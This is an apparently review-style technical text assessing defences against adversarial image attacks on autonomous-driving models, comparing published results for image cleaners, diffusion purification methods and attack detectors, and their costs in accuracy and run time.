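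Tests on rendered road scenes suggest that a planned path can survive image errors that badly hurt object detection. Engineers test driving software by reconstructing a recorded drive in three dimensions and rendering camera images from it. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, ran three object detectors on real and rendered versions of the same views. On rendered images, average precision fell from 32.2 to 13.5 for the weakest detector and from 38.4 to 29.1 for the most robust. Detections on the two versions also agreed less as distance increased. LPIPS, which compares two images using a neural network's features, predicted this agreement better than PSNR and SSIM did.

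Planning scores changed far less. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), rendering made a planner's map of its surroundings worse, but its driving score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) found very similar displacement errors on original and rendered images for two planners, UniAD and VAD, over 14 recorded sequences. These results average over mostly ordinary driving, where the right path is often to continue the current one regardless of what is visible in the distance, so they are weak evidence about the few frames in which the right path depends on a distant car.

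### Why regression is less forgiving than classification

A classifier outputs the class with the highest score. If that score exceeds the next highest by m and cleaning changes every score by less than m/2, the label stays the same, so cleaning does not affect accuracy on that image. A predicted distance or steering angle has no such margin, so any nonzero J(x) · r changes it.

In the classifier results of Huang and colleagues, accuracy on clean images was 91.3% without a cleaner and between 90.6% and 92.8% with one. Accuracy changed this little even though the PSNR was 30 to 32 decibels, which means that the cleaners changed the images by a root-mean-square amount of 6 to 8 steps out of 255, as large as a common perturbation budget. These results do not show that a driving model's predicted path would be equally stable.

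When cleaning changes a label, the answer is wrong, whereas a small shift in a steering angle is only a small error. Planners that select from a list of candidate paths also switch abruptly, so cleaning is likely to cause rare but large changes in their output on unattacked images, which an average over many frames can hide.

### What each remedy gives up

Designers can add clean images to the training set, using each image as its own target, as Kyrkou et al. and Akhtar et al. did. If a share q of the training pairs is clean, training minimises q times the error on clean images plus (1 − q) times the error on attacked images. A larger q pushes the cleaner towards copying its input, including weak perturbations. Designers face a similar choice over the strength of the training attacks, which affected the robustness of Huang et al.'s filtering cleaner. One version kept 92.8% accuracy on clean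 images but only 0.4% under PGD at a budget of 0.01, while another had 79.1% accuracy on clean images and 52.5% under the same attack.

A residual design, such as Liao and colleagues' pixel-trained U-Net, subtracts an estimated perturbation n(x) from the input, so r equals −n(x). This design loses some protection because the direct path from input to output also carries the attack.

A loss on the predicted path penalizes the shift directly. For a clean image, L_path is, to first order, the average size of J(x) · r over the waypoints. Training therefore suppresses the few components of r that move the path but does not constrain the others, so the image itself may get worse. In recent work on restoring blurred, noisy or low-resolution images, the reported effects on image quality differ. *TaskTok* (2026) improves recognition but does not always achieve the best PSNR or LPIPS, whereas *TaskIR*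 (2026) reports competitive PSNR and SSIM even after training with feedback from the recognition task. Neither paper deals with attacks or driving.

The other drawback is that the cleaner depends on one driving model. Engineers need that model's gradients to train the cleaner, and may have to retrain the cleaner after each model update. A traffic-light detector that uses the same cleaned images may also lose details it needs, because the training loss has no term for preserving them.

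The opposite approach is to retrain the driving model f on reconstructed images so that it tolerates r. Lindström and colleagues tried this with rendered images. The weakest detector's precision rose from 13.5 to 23.5 on rendered images and fell from 32.2 to 31.2 on real ones. A second detector gained 9.1 points on rendered images and lost 3.5 on real ones. The most robust detector gained 2.6 points on rendered images and lost none on real ones. A loss on real images hardly matters if the system cleans every frame, but it matters if a gate lets some frames through uncleaned. Engineers must also test the driving model again after retraining, and retraining cannot recover a car that the cleaner has erased from the image.

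### AutoJoin: denoising and steering in one network

Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022), in *AutoJoin*, train both tasks together. They split a steering model into an encoder and a regression head, which computes the angle, and attach a decoder to the encoder. In each training step, the encoder turns a disturbed image into features. The decoder uses these to reconstruct the clean image x, and the head uses them to predict the steering angle a. The loss adds the two errors,

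L = λ₁ · ℓ₂(x′, x) + λ₂ · ℓ₁(a′, a),

where x′ is the reconstruction and a′ the predicted angle. The steering term has ten times the weight of the reconstruction term on three datasets, and a tenth of it on the fourth, Waymo. Training starts with clean images and raises the maximum strength of the disturbances only when the loss has fallen.

AutoJoin discards its decoder after training. The steering head never receives a reconstructed image, so the r in the first-order account disappears. For the same reason, AutoJoin is a method for training a driving model and cannot protect an existing one without changing it.

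The training disturbances are ordinary image corruptions. Twelve raise or lower one colour channel, or the hue, saturation or brightness, and the other three are noise, blur and lens distortion. Villarreal and colleagues call the method "gradient-free adversarial training", although the corruptions were not chosen to mislead the model. The tests use more than 5 million images and cover clean frames, single corruptions, combined corruptions, and corruptions not used in training, such as fog, snow and motion blur.

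The table gives the mean steering error in degrees. The second row for each dataset is a control, added in a later version of the paper, in which the ordinary model is trained on the same 15 corruptions without the rest of AutoJoin. "Shen" is an earlier method that picks the most damaging corruptions before each round of training and ends with fine-tuning on clean images.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
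|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen: clean images only | 3.35 | 11.33 | 25.03 | 10.94 |
| SullyChen: with corruptions | 4.73 | 5.97 | 11.93 | 7.24 |
| SullyChen: Shen | 3.08 | 3.76 | 16.27 | 6.01 |
| SullyChen: AutoJoin | 2.86 | 3.53 | 11.21 | 5.12 |
| A2D2 (Audi): clean images only | 8.07 | 21.42 | 28.55 | 26.72 |
| A2D2: with corruptions | 8.33 | 8.64 | 10.39 | 10.49 |
| A2D2: Shen | 7.74 | 8.32 | 15.06 | 9.99 |
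| A2D2: AutoJoin | 6.79 | 7.07 | 8.58 | 8.23 |
| Honda: clean images only | 1.63 | 11.86 | 22.73 | 13.65 |
| Honda: with corruptions | 2.27 | 3.30 | 39.12 | 4.92 |
| Honda: Shen | 0.93 | 2.52 | 13.20 | 4.94 |
| Honda: AutoJoin | 1.12 | 1.98 | 14.56 | 2.89 |
| Waymo: clean images only | 19.53 | 31.78 | 55.81 | 24.22 |
| Waymo: with corruptions | 20.15 | 20.29 | 24.94 | 21.06 |
| Waymo: Shen | 18.01 | 19.77 | 20.28 | 18.77 |
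| Waymo: AutoJoin | 18.02 | 19.30 | 26.42 | 19.10 |

Simply adding corruptions to the training images raised the error on clean images on all four datasets, by 3% to 41%. AutoJoin lowered it on all four, by 8% to 31%, so a model can become robust to corruptions without losing accuracy on clean images. Shen's method had lower errors than AutoJoin on clean and combined images from Honda and on three of the four Waymo tests. The AutoJoin paper's claim of improving clean performance by "up to 300%" compares AutoJoin's gain in accuracy with Shen's gain. AutoJoin reduced the error on clean SullyChen images by 15%.

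Denoising explains only part of this. On SullyChen, the ordinary model trained with corruptions had an error of 4.73° on clean images. AutoJoin's error was 3.09° without its denoising decoder and 2.86° with it. Most of the improvement over plain corruption training therefore came from other parts of the procedure, perhaps the gradual increase in corruption strength.

In another experiment, Villarreal and colleagues came closer to placing a cleaner before a driving model. They added a loss for the angle predicted from the reconstructed image and gave it ten times the weight of the other two losses. The error on clean images rose from 2.86° to 5.08° on SullyChen, from 6.79° to 7.42° on A2D2 and from 1.12° to 14.98° on Honda. They suspect that the reconstructions had lost information. On Waymo, the error was exactly 18.00° on clean, combined and unseen images. This was an apparent improvement,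 but a network that outputs nearly the same angle for every image would produce the same pattern. If this one did, AutoJoin's 18.02° on clean Waymo images is no better than a constant guess.

Villarreal and colleagues also tested images from gradient attacks on A2D2. They measured accuracy as the share of predicted angles within a threshold of the true one, averaged over six thresholds from 1.5° to 75°. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, AutoJoin scored 81.1%, Shen 76.9% and the model trained on clean images 51.1%. But the attacks targeted a model trained only on clean images, so the results measure how well perturbations made for one network transfer to another. An attacker with AutoJoin's weights could reduce its accuracy further.

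Later work studies full planners. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains UniAD and VAD on deliberate attacks. Under attacks computed on an ordinary UniAD, it reports an average path error of 1.61 metres with this training and 1.93 metres without it. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adapts the planner while it runs. Under severe random noise, which is an ordinary corruption rather than a deliberate attack, this recovered on average only 36.4% of the lost path accuracy and reversed only 30.0% of the increase in collision rate across six planners.

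### When the clean cost is worth paying

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cleaner raises a driving model's mean path error from 0.70 to 0.75 metres on clean frames (c = 0.05) and lowers it from 2.0 to 1.0 metres on attacked frames (b = 1.0). By the earlier break-even rule, the cleaner lowers the mean error over all frames only if the share of attacked frames exceeds c/(b + c) = 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, which is nearly three minutes in an hour of driving. If 1% of frames are attacked, the cleaner raises the mean error from 0.713 to 0.753 metres, but if 20% are attacked, it lowers the error from 0.96 to 0.80 metres.

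Halving the error that cleaning adds on unattacked images, from 0.05 to 0.025 metres, lowers the threshold to 2.4%. An attacker who takes the cleaner into account raises the threshold. If such an attack raised the error after cleaning from 1.0 to 1.8 metres, and cleaning still added 0.05 metres on unattacked images, the benefit would shrink to 0.2 metres and the threshold would rise to 20%.

Few cars are likely to be under attack for three minutes of every hour, so this cleaner would not be worth using if mean error were all that mattered. But the mean increase can be small despite large errors on a few frames, and an extra error of 2 metres can put the car in the next lane. An average increase of 0.05 metres could be an extra 5 centimetres on every frame, which may be harmless, or an extra 5 metres on one frame in a hundred, where the cleaner erased a vehicle.

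The same calculation can use the chance of a dangerous path instead of metres. Suppose the cleaner raises that chance on clean frames from one in a million to two in a million, and cuts it on attacked frames from 10% to 1%. Cleaning then lowers the overall chance of a dangerous path if more than about one frame in 90,000 is attacked, or one every two and a half hours at ten frames a second. These figures are also invented, but they show that the choice of measure can change the threshold by a factor of thousands.

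Even a count of dangerous frames leaves out timing. An attacker can wait for a junction or a bend, where a wrong path does the most harm. Errors on clean frames matter more when they persist, because small shifts in the same direction carry the car sideways, while shifts in random directions partly cancel. Goff and colleagues describe how small errors compound, as each one changes what the camera sees next and can lead the car into situations absent from its training.

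## Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification adds enough random noise to an image to swamp any perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on ordinary images. This is intended to remove the perturbation too. The method needs no examples of attacks, unlike a cleaner trained on pairs of attacked and clean images. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022 to protect image classifiers.

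### How DiffPure works

To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise of random strength to clean images. A network D learns to estimate the original image x from the noisy version x_t by minimising the squared error ‖D(x_t) − x‖². Training requires neither labels nor access to the model that the cleaner will protect.

DiffPure's first step in cleaning an image is to add noise:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n.

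Here n is standard Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for every colour value, and a is the share of the signal's variance that survives. With a = 1 the image stays as it was, and with a = 0 only noise is left. For an attacked image x + δ, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, write the result as

x_t = √a · x + √a · δ + √(1 − a) · n.

The perturbation is still there, slightly shrunk and buried in noise.

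DiffPure then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, D estimates the clean image, and the algorithm moves the noisy image part of the way towards that estimate. Because D minimises squared error, a single jump from heavy noise would give a blurred average of possible scenes. Taking small steps instead leads to one of those scenes. The protected model receives the final image.

Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. But Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the proof does not guarantee that the cleaned image still shows the same thing. After heavy noise, denoising can produce a convincing image of something else, an outcome they call purification error.

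### How much noise to add

Diffusion models usually work on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the scale from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063. With a = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32, and the perturbation shrinks to √0.9 × 0.063, or about 0.06. In any single colour value, the standard deviation of the noise is therefore about five times the size of the perturbation.

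A worn lane line only 8 brightness levels lighter than the asphalt has the same contrast, so the noise hides it too. The denoiser must infer the line from the surrounding pixels and from what roads usually look like. Larger lines are easier to recover because averaging over m colour values divides the noise by √m. A nearby stretch 3 pixels wide and 100 long covers 900 colour values, reducing the noise to about 0.01, well below the line's contrast of 0.06. A distant dash of 2 × 4 pixels covers only 24, which leaves noise of about 0.065. The denoiser can then hardly tell a real dash from a chance fluctuation, so it may erase the dash or invent one.

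The same kind of averaging could bring back the perturbation. In the linear approximation used earlier, a perturbation's effects add up while those of random noise mostly cancel. Over the 4.32 million values of a camera image, the perturbation's total effect would be about 390 times that of the noise. This suggests that noise alone may not stop an attack, although noise this strong takes the model well outside the range where the approximation is accurate. The denoiser has to remove the perturbation, and it tends to do so because it has learned the patterns of ordinary scenes, not attacks. However, an adaptive attacker can search for perturbations that the denoiser preserves.

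*LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) puts DiffPure's noising at 7.5% to 15% of the full process from image to pure noise, depending on the dataset. On the usual noise schedule, a is then between about 0.94 and 0.79. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists DiffPure's accuracy at three higher noise levels on ImageNet and on SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers. The attack is PGD+EOT, where EOT (expectation over transformation) averages the gradient over several runs of the cleaner because each run draws different noise.

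| Share of the full process | Approximate a | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 | 74.0% | 40.6% | 92.6% | 35.5% |
| 30% | 0.40 | 72.9% | 48.2% | 85.7% | 45.1% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 61.7% | 41.7% | 73.6% | 43.6% |

On ImageNet, raising the level from 20% to 30% improved accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy only slightly. Raising it to 40% made both worse, because purification also removes details that the classifier needs. The best level therefore depends on the images. On SVHN, raising it from 20% to 30% already reduced clean accuracy by seven percentage points.

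### Segmentation, depth and retrieval

Most tests of diffusion purification use only classifiers. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four tasks: classifying photographs, labelling their pixels, estimating depth in indoor scenes, and retrieving pictures of the same building. All four used DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, with a separate output head for each task. Images measured 224 × 224 pixels, and the perturbation budget was 3/255.

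Their cleaner adds noise once, at the level of step 10 or step 396 of the diffusion process, and denoises in a single step, so its results may differ from DiffPure's. If the model follows the usual schedule of 1,000 steps, the low setting has a ≈ 0.998 and the high one a ≈ 0.20. The table gives results for the smallest DINOv2 model. Higher is better for every measure except depth error. "Adaptive" means the attacker computed gradients through the denoiser at the same noise level.

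| Images | Cleaning | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap | Depth error | Retrieval precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 94.9% | 79.3% | 0.55 | 84.5% |
| Clean | Low noise | 95.5% | 79.0% | 0.58 | 83.8% |
| Clean | High noise | 80.6% | 61.3% | 0.79 | 62.0% |
| PGD | None | 0.0% | 10.5% | 6.4 | 0.5% |
| PGD | Low noise | 46.3% | 54.6% | 1.4 | 81.7% |
| Adaptive PGD | Low noise | 0.0% | 12.4% | 6.1 | 0.5% |
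| PGD | High noise | 79.4% | 61.5% | 0.8 | 64.6% |
| Adaptive PGD | High noise | 64.5% | 52.4% | 1.1 | 54.6% |

Low noise barely affected clean images, but an adaptive attack removed nearly all of its protection. An attack called SIA, which randomly shifts, flips or rescales the image while computing the perturbation, reduced classification accuracy to 2.2% even without using the denoiser.

High noise made ordinary PGD almost harmless but made results on clean images much worse. Classification accuracy fell by 15%, segmentation overlap by 23% and retrieval precision by 27%. The depth error rose by 44%, and by 57% with the largest DINOv2 model. Blurring the images instead raised the depth error only to 0.65. Depth estimation is the closest of these tasks to what a driving model does, since it outputs a distance. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from a photograph, and the segmentation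 map was empty.

In Belousov and colleagues' results, attacks computed through high-noise denoising were ineffective against undefended and low-noise systems. Against high-noise cleaning, however, they were the most damaging attacks on classification, and PGD computed this way cut accuracy from 80.6% to 64.5%. The paper nevertheless describes these attacks as ineffective whatever the defence. Each attack step used a single noise sample, so an attacker who averages over several samples might do more damage.

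### Three ways to keep more of the image

Pei and colleagues vary the noise across the image. They build a mask M from the classifier's internal responses, marking the regions that influence it most. These regions receive heavy noise and the rest receives light noise:

x_mixed = M · x_heavy + (1 − M) · x_light.

The diffusion model first repairs the marked regions, using the lightly noised surroundings as a guide, until the noise is equal everywhere. It then denoises the whole image as usual.

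With a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, the method reached 74.5% accuracy on clean images and 60.1% under PGD+EOT, compared with 72.9% and 48.2% for DiffPure's best result in the same table. On CIFAR-10, it kept 93.2% accuracy on clean images, with 59.4% under PGD+EOT and 80.5% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The 59.4% figure is the better measure of robustness because an attacker can choose the more damaging attack.

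The same rule could be risky for a driving model because it would add the most noise to the regions that influence the model most, which are likely to include the car ahead and the lane markings. On SVHN, where the digits fill much of the image, clean accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 95.6% for another purification method.

NADD starts from much heavier noise. In tests on CIFAR-10, robustness peaked when the noise had a standard deviation of 16, equivalent to a ≈ 0.004. Almost nothing of the image remains visible at that level, so NADD uses the original input to steer the denoising. Each update is a weighted mix,

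(1 − w) · (the denoiser's step) + w · (a step towards the input plus a random offset).

The offset keeps the result from exactly matching an input that may contain an attack. The weight w shrinks as the noise falls and drops to zero below a chosen noise level, so the final steps use only the denoiser.

When Nguyen and colleagues left this correction on until the end, accuracy under attack was close to zero because the process had rebuilt the perturbation. Switching it off earlier improved robustness at first but lowered clean accuracy. Choosing when to stop the correction in NADD therefore still involves a trade-off between removing the attack and keeping the scene.

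On ImageNet, NADD reached 76.2% accuracy on clean images and 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two percentage points above the best earlier purification method in its comparison. That lead is uncertain because Nguyen and colleagues measured the AutoAttack accuracy on 512 images, which gives a sampling error of about two points.

*DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) shortens the denoising by training a consistency model, which learns to jump from any point on the path between noise and image straight to the image. The method adds perturbations computed with PGD against a ResNet-50 during training and trains the model to recover the clean image. DBLP therefore loses DiffPure's independence from particular attacks. It also extracts outlines from the input at several levels of blur and uses them to guide the reconstruction.

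DBLP lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 80.6% to 78.2%. Accuracy was 75.6% under PGD with 100 steps at 4/255, and 74.2% with 200 steps at 8/255. Its paper does not state whether the attacker's gradients passed through the cleaner, so these attacks may not have accounted for the defence. Under Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model, accuracy at 8/255 fell to 63.0% after only ten steps. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset, a perturbation limited per pixel cut accuracy from 94.8% to 58.4%.

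DBLP's cleaned images differed from the originals by a root mean square of about 13/255, more than three times the perturbation budget of 4/255. Some of this difference may come from compression, since DBLP builds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which compresses images as strongly as the autoencoder in Goff and colleagues' test on driving video.

| Method, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean | Attacked | Attack and stated budget | Attack includes the cleaner |
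|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise varied across the image | 74.5% | 60.1% | PGD+EOT, 8/255 | Yes |
| NADD | 76.2% | 44.2% | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Yes |
| DBLP | 78.0% | 74.8% | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Not stated |

These rows can't be ranked against each other, and even the stated attack budgets are doubtful. Pei and colleagues report the same accuracies for three adversarially trained classifiers as Nguyen and colleagues do, but under a different attack with twice the budget, so at least one of the two groups has mislabeled the results.

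Nguyen and colleagues also call 44.23% a record for both purification and adversarial training, but their comparison leaves out larger networks. The results table for DBLP includes an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L with 77.0% accuracy on clean images and 57.7% under AutoAttack at the same budget of 4/255.

None of these tests involved a driving model, although other researchers have used DiffPIR, a diffusion-based cleaning method, to clean images before OpenPilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, processes them. In video, purification adds new random noise to each frame, so the denoiser may draw the same faint lane line slightly differently from one frame to the next. These differences could mislead a model that estimates speed by comparing frames.

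### Run time and the camera's frame interval

A camera that records 20 frames a second delivers a new image every 50 milliseconds, and one that records 10 delivers one every 100 milliseconds. For one processor to handle every frame, the cleaner and the driving model must together finish within that interval.

| Method | Image size | Hardware | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 256 × 256 | One Nvidia H100 | 4.13 s |
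| NADD, 29 steps | 256 × 256 | One Nvidia H100 | 1.08 s |
| Noise varied across the image, 10 steps | 32 × 32 | Not stated | 7 s |
| DBLP | Not stated | Not stated | About 0.2 s |

NADD takes about 1.1 seconds to clean an image, or 11 frame intervals at 10 frames a second, even on a data-centre processor far more powerful than a typical car computer. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 15 metres in that time. Nguyen and colleagues claim a 47-fold speed-up, but this is relative to a method that runs the diffusion model eight times per image. NADD is less than four times as fast as DiffPure.

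DBLP takes 0.2 seconds, or two frame intervals at 10 frames a second and four at 20. Huang and colleagues call this real-time, but it's hard to judge what a car would need without knowing the hardware and image size. Their figure for DiffPure is about 53 seconds, almost 13 times the figure in the table above, so run times from different papers are not comparable. Dai and colleagues claim an average speed-up of 44 times over existing diffusion defences. Their method slightly blurs the image to weaken the perturbation, then restores detail with a diffusion model built for enlarging images.

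A camera frame of 900 × 1,600 pixels also has 22 times as many pixels as these 256 × 256 test images. If run time grew in proportion, NADD would need about 24 seconds per frame, and a planner on NAVSIM receives eight camera images at a time. Several processors working on different frames in parallel could keep up with the camera, but each planned path would still be based on an old image. Shrinking the frames first would save time but lose detail in distant cars and lane markings.

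LightPure was an early attempt to make diffusion purification fast enough for cars, drones and robots. It replaces the repeated denoising steps with one pass through a generator trained against a discriminator. In an initial design with one noising step, the generator mostly learned to copy its input, including the perturbation. Khalili and colleagues therefore add noise twice during training and once when cleaning, so that the generator learns to handle input that is already perturbed. A structural similarity term in the loss helps preserve the image's content.

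They ran it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded systems, and reported run times up to ten times shorter than DiffPure's. Clean accuracy fell by about 4% on CIFAR-10 and by less than 0.01% on German traffic signs. Accuracy under attack averaged more than 80% across these two datasets when the attacker used substitute models. It was lower when the attacker had full access to the cleaner and classifier, especially on CIFAR-10.

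All of these results come from small classification images. The CIFAR-10 images and cropped traffic signs were 32 × 32 pixels, and a further test used 64 × 64. A 900 × 1,600 camera frame has about 1,400 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 image. The signs were also already cropped, so the tests do not show whether LightPure would preserve a distant sign, car or lane line in a full road scene.

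## Cleaning only the images flagged as attacked

A diffusion model that needs a second per image cannot keep up with a camera, and even a fast cleaner adds error to frames that nobody attacked. A gate limits both problems by cleaning only the frames that look attacked. For each image, the system computes a score s(x) and compares it with a threshold θ:

output = f(x) if s(x) ≤ θ, and f(g(x)) if s(x) > θ.

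HdM Stuttgart (2020) describes a version of this for image classifiers. Engineers train an autoencoder to keep the classifier's predicted probabilities the same before and after reconstruction, and the system uses the reconstruction only when the score is above the threshold.

A clean frame that scores below the threshold reaches the driving model unchanged, so the defense doesn't affect accuracy on it. A clean frame above the threshold is a false alarm, and an attacked frame below it is a miss. The gate also reduces average computing time, but during an attack every frame may exceed the threshold, so the cleaner must still be able to process frames as fast as the camera produces them.

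### Reconstruction error as the score

Many detectors use an autoencoder h trained only on clean images, and take its mean squared error as the score,

s(x) = ‖x − h(x)‖² / N,

where N is the number of colour values. Suppose h removes a perturbation δ completely, so that h(x + δ) = h(x). The score of the attacked image is then

s(x + δ) = s(x) + 2δ · (x − h(x)) / N + ‖δ‖² / N.

If the perturbation is unrelated to the reconstruction error, the middle term averages out and the score increases by at most ε². If h instead copies the perturbation, so that h(x + δ) = h(x) + δ, the score does not change.

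The cleaners in *AdvFilter* reconstructed clean images at 30 to 32 decibels, which corresponds to scores between 0.00100 and 0.00063. A perturbation of 8/255 in every colour value adds 0.00098, which at least roughly doubles the score. A perturbation of 2/255 adds only 0.00006, or 6 to 10%. But a clean frame reconstructed at 30 decibels scores 58% higher than one at 32, perhaps because it shows foliage instead of empty road. Perturbations of 2/255 can still badly mislead a steering model, so the variation between clean frames can easily hide a dangerous attack.

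Engineers usually choose the threshold from the false-alarm rate they will accept. *DeepGuard* (2021), an autoencoder-based monitor for driving models, sets the threshold θ = F⁻¹(1 − α), where F is the distribution of reconstruction errors in normal driving and α is the false-alarm rate. With its example of α = 0.02, a monitor checking 10 frames a second would raise 720 false alarms an hour.

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, but notes that the best threshold depends on how likely an attack is. Its results on handwritten digits also show that detection depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. With one of its networks, 0% of untargeted FGSM and PGD attacks went undetected, compared with 63% of C&W attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that works.

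Other scores also have problems. *FlowPure* (2025) describes a detector called BEYOND, which compares an image with altered copies of itself and checks whether the predicted label and the internal features stay similar. A model that predicts a steering angle has no label to compare, though the feature comparison could still work. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) measures how much a deepfake detector's output changes when the image is smoothed. For one detector, this score ranked an attacked image above an unattacked one 99.7% of the time. That figure fell to 53.0%, close to chance, when the unattacked images were JPEG-compressed photographs. A gate tested only on uncompressed images could therefore fail on a camera that compresses its video.

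### The 2023 detector for a steering model

Hussain and Hong (2023), in *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested reconstruction error as a way to detect attacks on DAVE-2, Nvidia's network for steering from a front camera. They trained a nine-layer autoencoder on normal driving images and added four kinds of random noise to other images. They also adapted three black-box attacks (square, HopSkipJump and boundary) from classifiers to steering models.

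The table shows their results at a threshold of 0.05. The last column gives the share of flagged images that contained an attack or added noise.

| Disturbance | Detected | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 93% | 9.4% | 26.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 83% | 14.6% | 37.3% |
| Impulse noise | 82% | 10% | 20.7% |
| Speckle noise | 93% | 9% | 26.2% |
| Square | 93.1% | 9.4% | 26% |
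| HopSkipJump | 93% | 9% | 26% |
| Boundary | 93.5% | 9.2% | 27% |

Most flags were false even though the detection rates were high, because clean images far outnumbered the disturbed ones. On the road, the imbalance would probably be greater. If attackers altered one frame in a thousand, about 99% of flags would be false at the rates for the square attack.

At runtime, Hussain and Hong used a lower threshold of 0.035. The detector then caught every frame from the three adapted attacks. For Gaussian noise, they report an average detection rate of 90.6%, but the rate was only 54.5% at the weakest strength, compared with 98.7% at the next and 100% at the three highest. The weakest noise, which the detector missed in nearly half of the frames, still moved the steering output by 0.61, about as much as the strongest noise did (0.60).

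Hussain and Hong conclude that autoencoders can detect any type of perturbation-based attack. The result for weak noise contradicts this, and they did not test any gradient attack, such as PGD. The study also covers only the detection step of a gate. It measures how much an attack changes the steering angle, but not the angle predicted from the reconstructed image.

Obvious changes are easier to flag. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) tested a driving model in CARLA, a driving simulator, against lines painted on the road to steer the car along a path the attacker chose. A detector trained only on attack-free driving flagged the attack in all 105 episodes. It could not distinguish attacks that caused a crash from those that did not, which matters if every alarm triggers a disruptive response.

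### AD2: comparing cameras and successive frames

A detector can also check for inconsistencies between images. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses three cameras with overlapping views and two successive frames from each. A small convolutional network reduces every image to 64 numbers. One transformer (a network that compares the items in a set with one another) then checks for inconsistencies between the cameras, and another checks for abrupt changes between the frames. The detector labels the input as benign or as one of three simulated attacks.

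Poltergeist uses sound waves to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. ESIA injects an electromagnetic signal that leaves coloured strips across the image. SNAL adds a small perturbation that makes object detectors identify objects that are not there.

Sahu and colleagues trained the AD2 detector on one CARLA route and tested it on another, where it labelled all 4,450 samples correctly. Two general anomaly detectors and a measure of image sharpness caught every blurred image but none of the SNAL images. CyberDet, a larger network trained on the same attacks, reached 98.1% accuracy. AD2 took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card, a negligible part of a camera's frame interval.

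The perfect score covers only attacks that the detector saw in training, so it is little evidence of how well the detector would catch new ones. It also doesn't show that the false-alarm rate is zero. The test contained 1,780 benign samples, and even if these were independent, seeing no false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second.

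AD2 doesn't clean images. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could switch the car to a backup controller that parks it safely, but they leave this to future work. A false alarm would then stop the car, which is far more disruptive than reconstructing one frame unnecessarily. Missing attacked frames can also be harmful. When Poltergeist blurred only one frame in eleven, the driving score of Transfuser, one of the two models tested, fell from 100 to 36 on a single simulated route.

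### NutVLM: a different treatment for each kind of attack

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, protect vision-language models, which take driving video and a written question and answer in words. Their detector, NutNet++, reconstructs the image in blocks and uses the pattern of errors to sort images into benign, patched and globally perturbed. It computes three quantities:

- the overall size of the error, M, which for video is the average over the worst 5% of blocks
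- the entropy of the error, H, which is high when the error is spread evenly over the image
- the local concentration, C, which is the share of the total error in the largest connected group of high-error blocks

NutNet++ combines C and H into C′ = C · (1 − H)^0.8, with H scaled to between 0 and 1. It flags an image when M > 0.2 or C′ > 0.03. It labels a flagged image as patched if C′ > 0.02 and as globally perturbed otherwise.

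The more elaborate score, C′, helps only with patches. Any image it flags counts as patched, because the threshold for flagging (0.03) is higher than the threshold for counting as patched (0.02). A global perturbation is therefore flagged as such only if M exceeds 0.2. This is the plain reconstruction-error test, which weak perturbations tend to escape.

NutVLM leaves benign images unchanged. It covers a patch with a grey mask, which removes the attack but doesn't restore what the patch was hiding. For a global perturbation, it doesn't change the pixels but may add corrective words to the question. It chooses these words with CLIP, a network that measures how well an image and a text match, and adds them only when the image and the original question match poorly.

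The table shows scores for Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving. CADA is an attack designed for such models. The scene score combines answer accuracy, language quality and a rating by a GPT model, while the sign score is the GPT rating alone.

| Images | Score | Without NutVLM | With NutVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scenes | Scene | 45.03 | 46.83 |
| Strongest global CADA attack | Scene | 40.86 | 41.74 |
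| PGD | Scene | 40.27 | 45.90 |
| FGSM | Scene | 44.43 | 43.16 |
| Clean signs | Sign | 55.57 | 56.07 |
| Strongest CADA patch attack | Sign | 50.86 | 53.64 |

NutVLM raised scores on clean scenes by 1.80 points. These scores should not have changed if NutNet++ had recognized every clean image as clean, so the increase suggests that NutVLM treated some of them as attacked and that the added words happened to help. The increase is also twice the gain under the strongest global attack, so part of the gain under attack may not come from undoing the attack.

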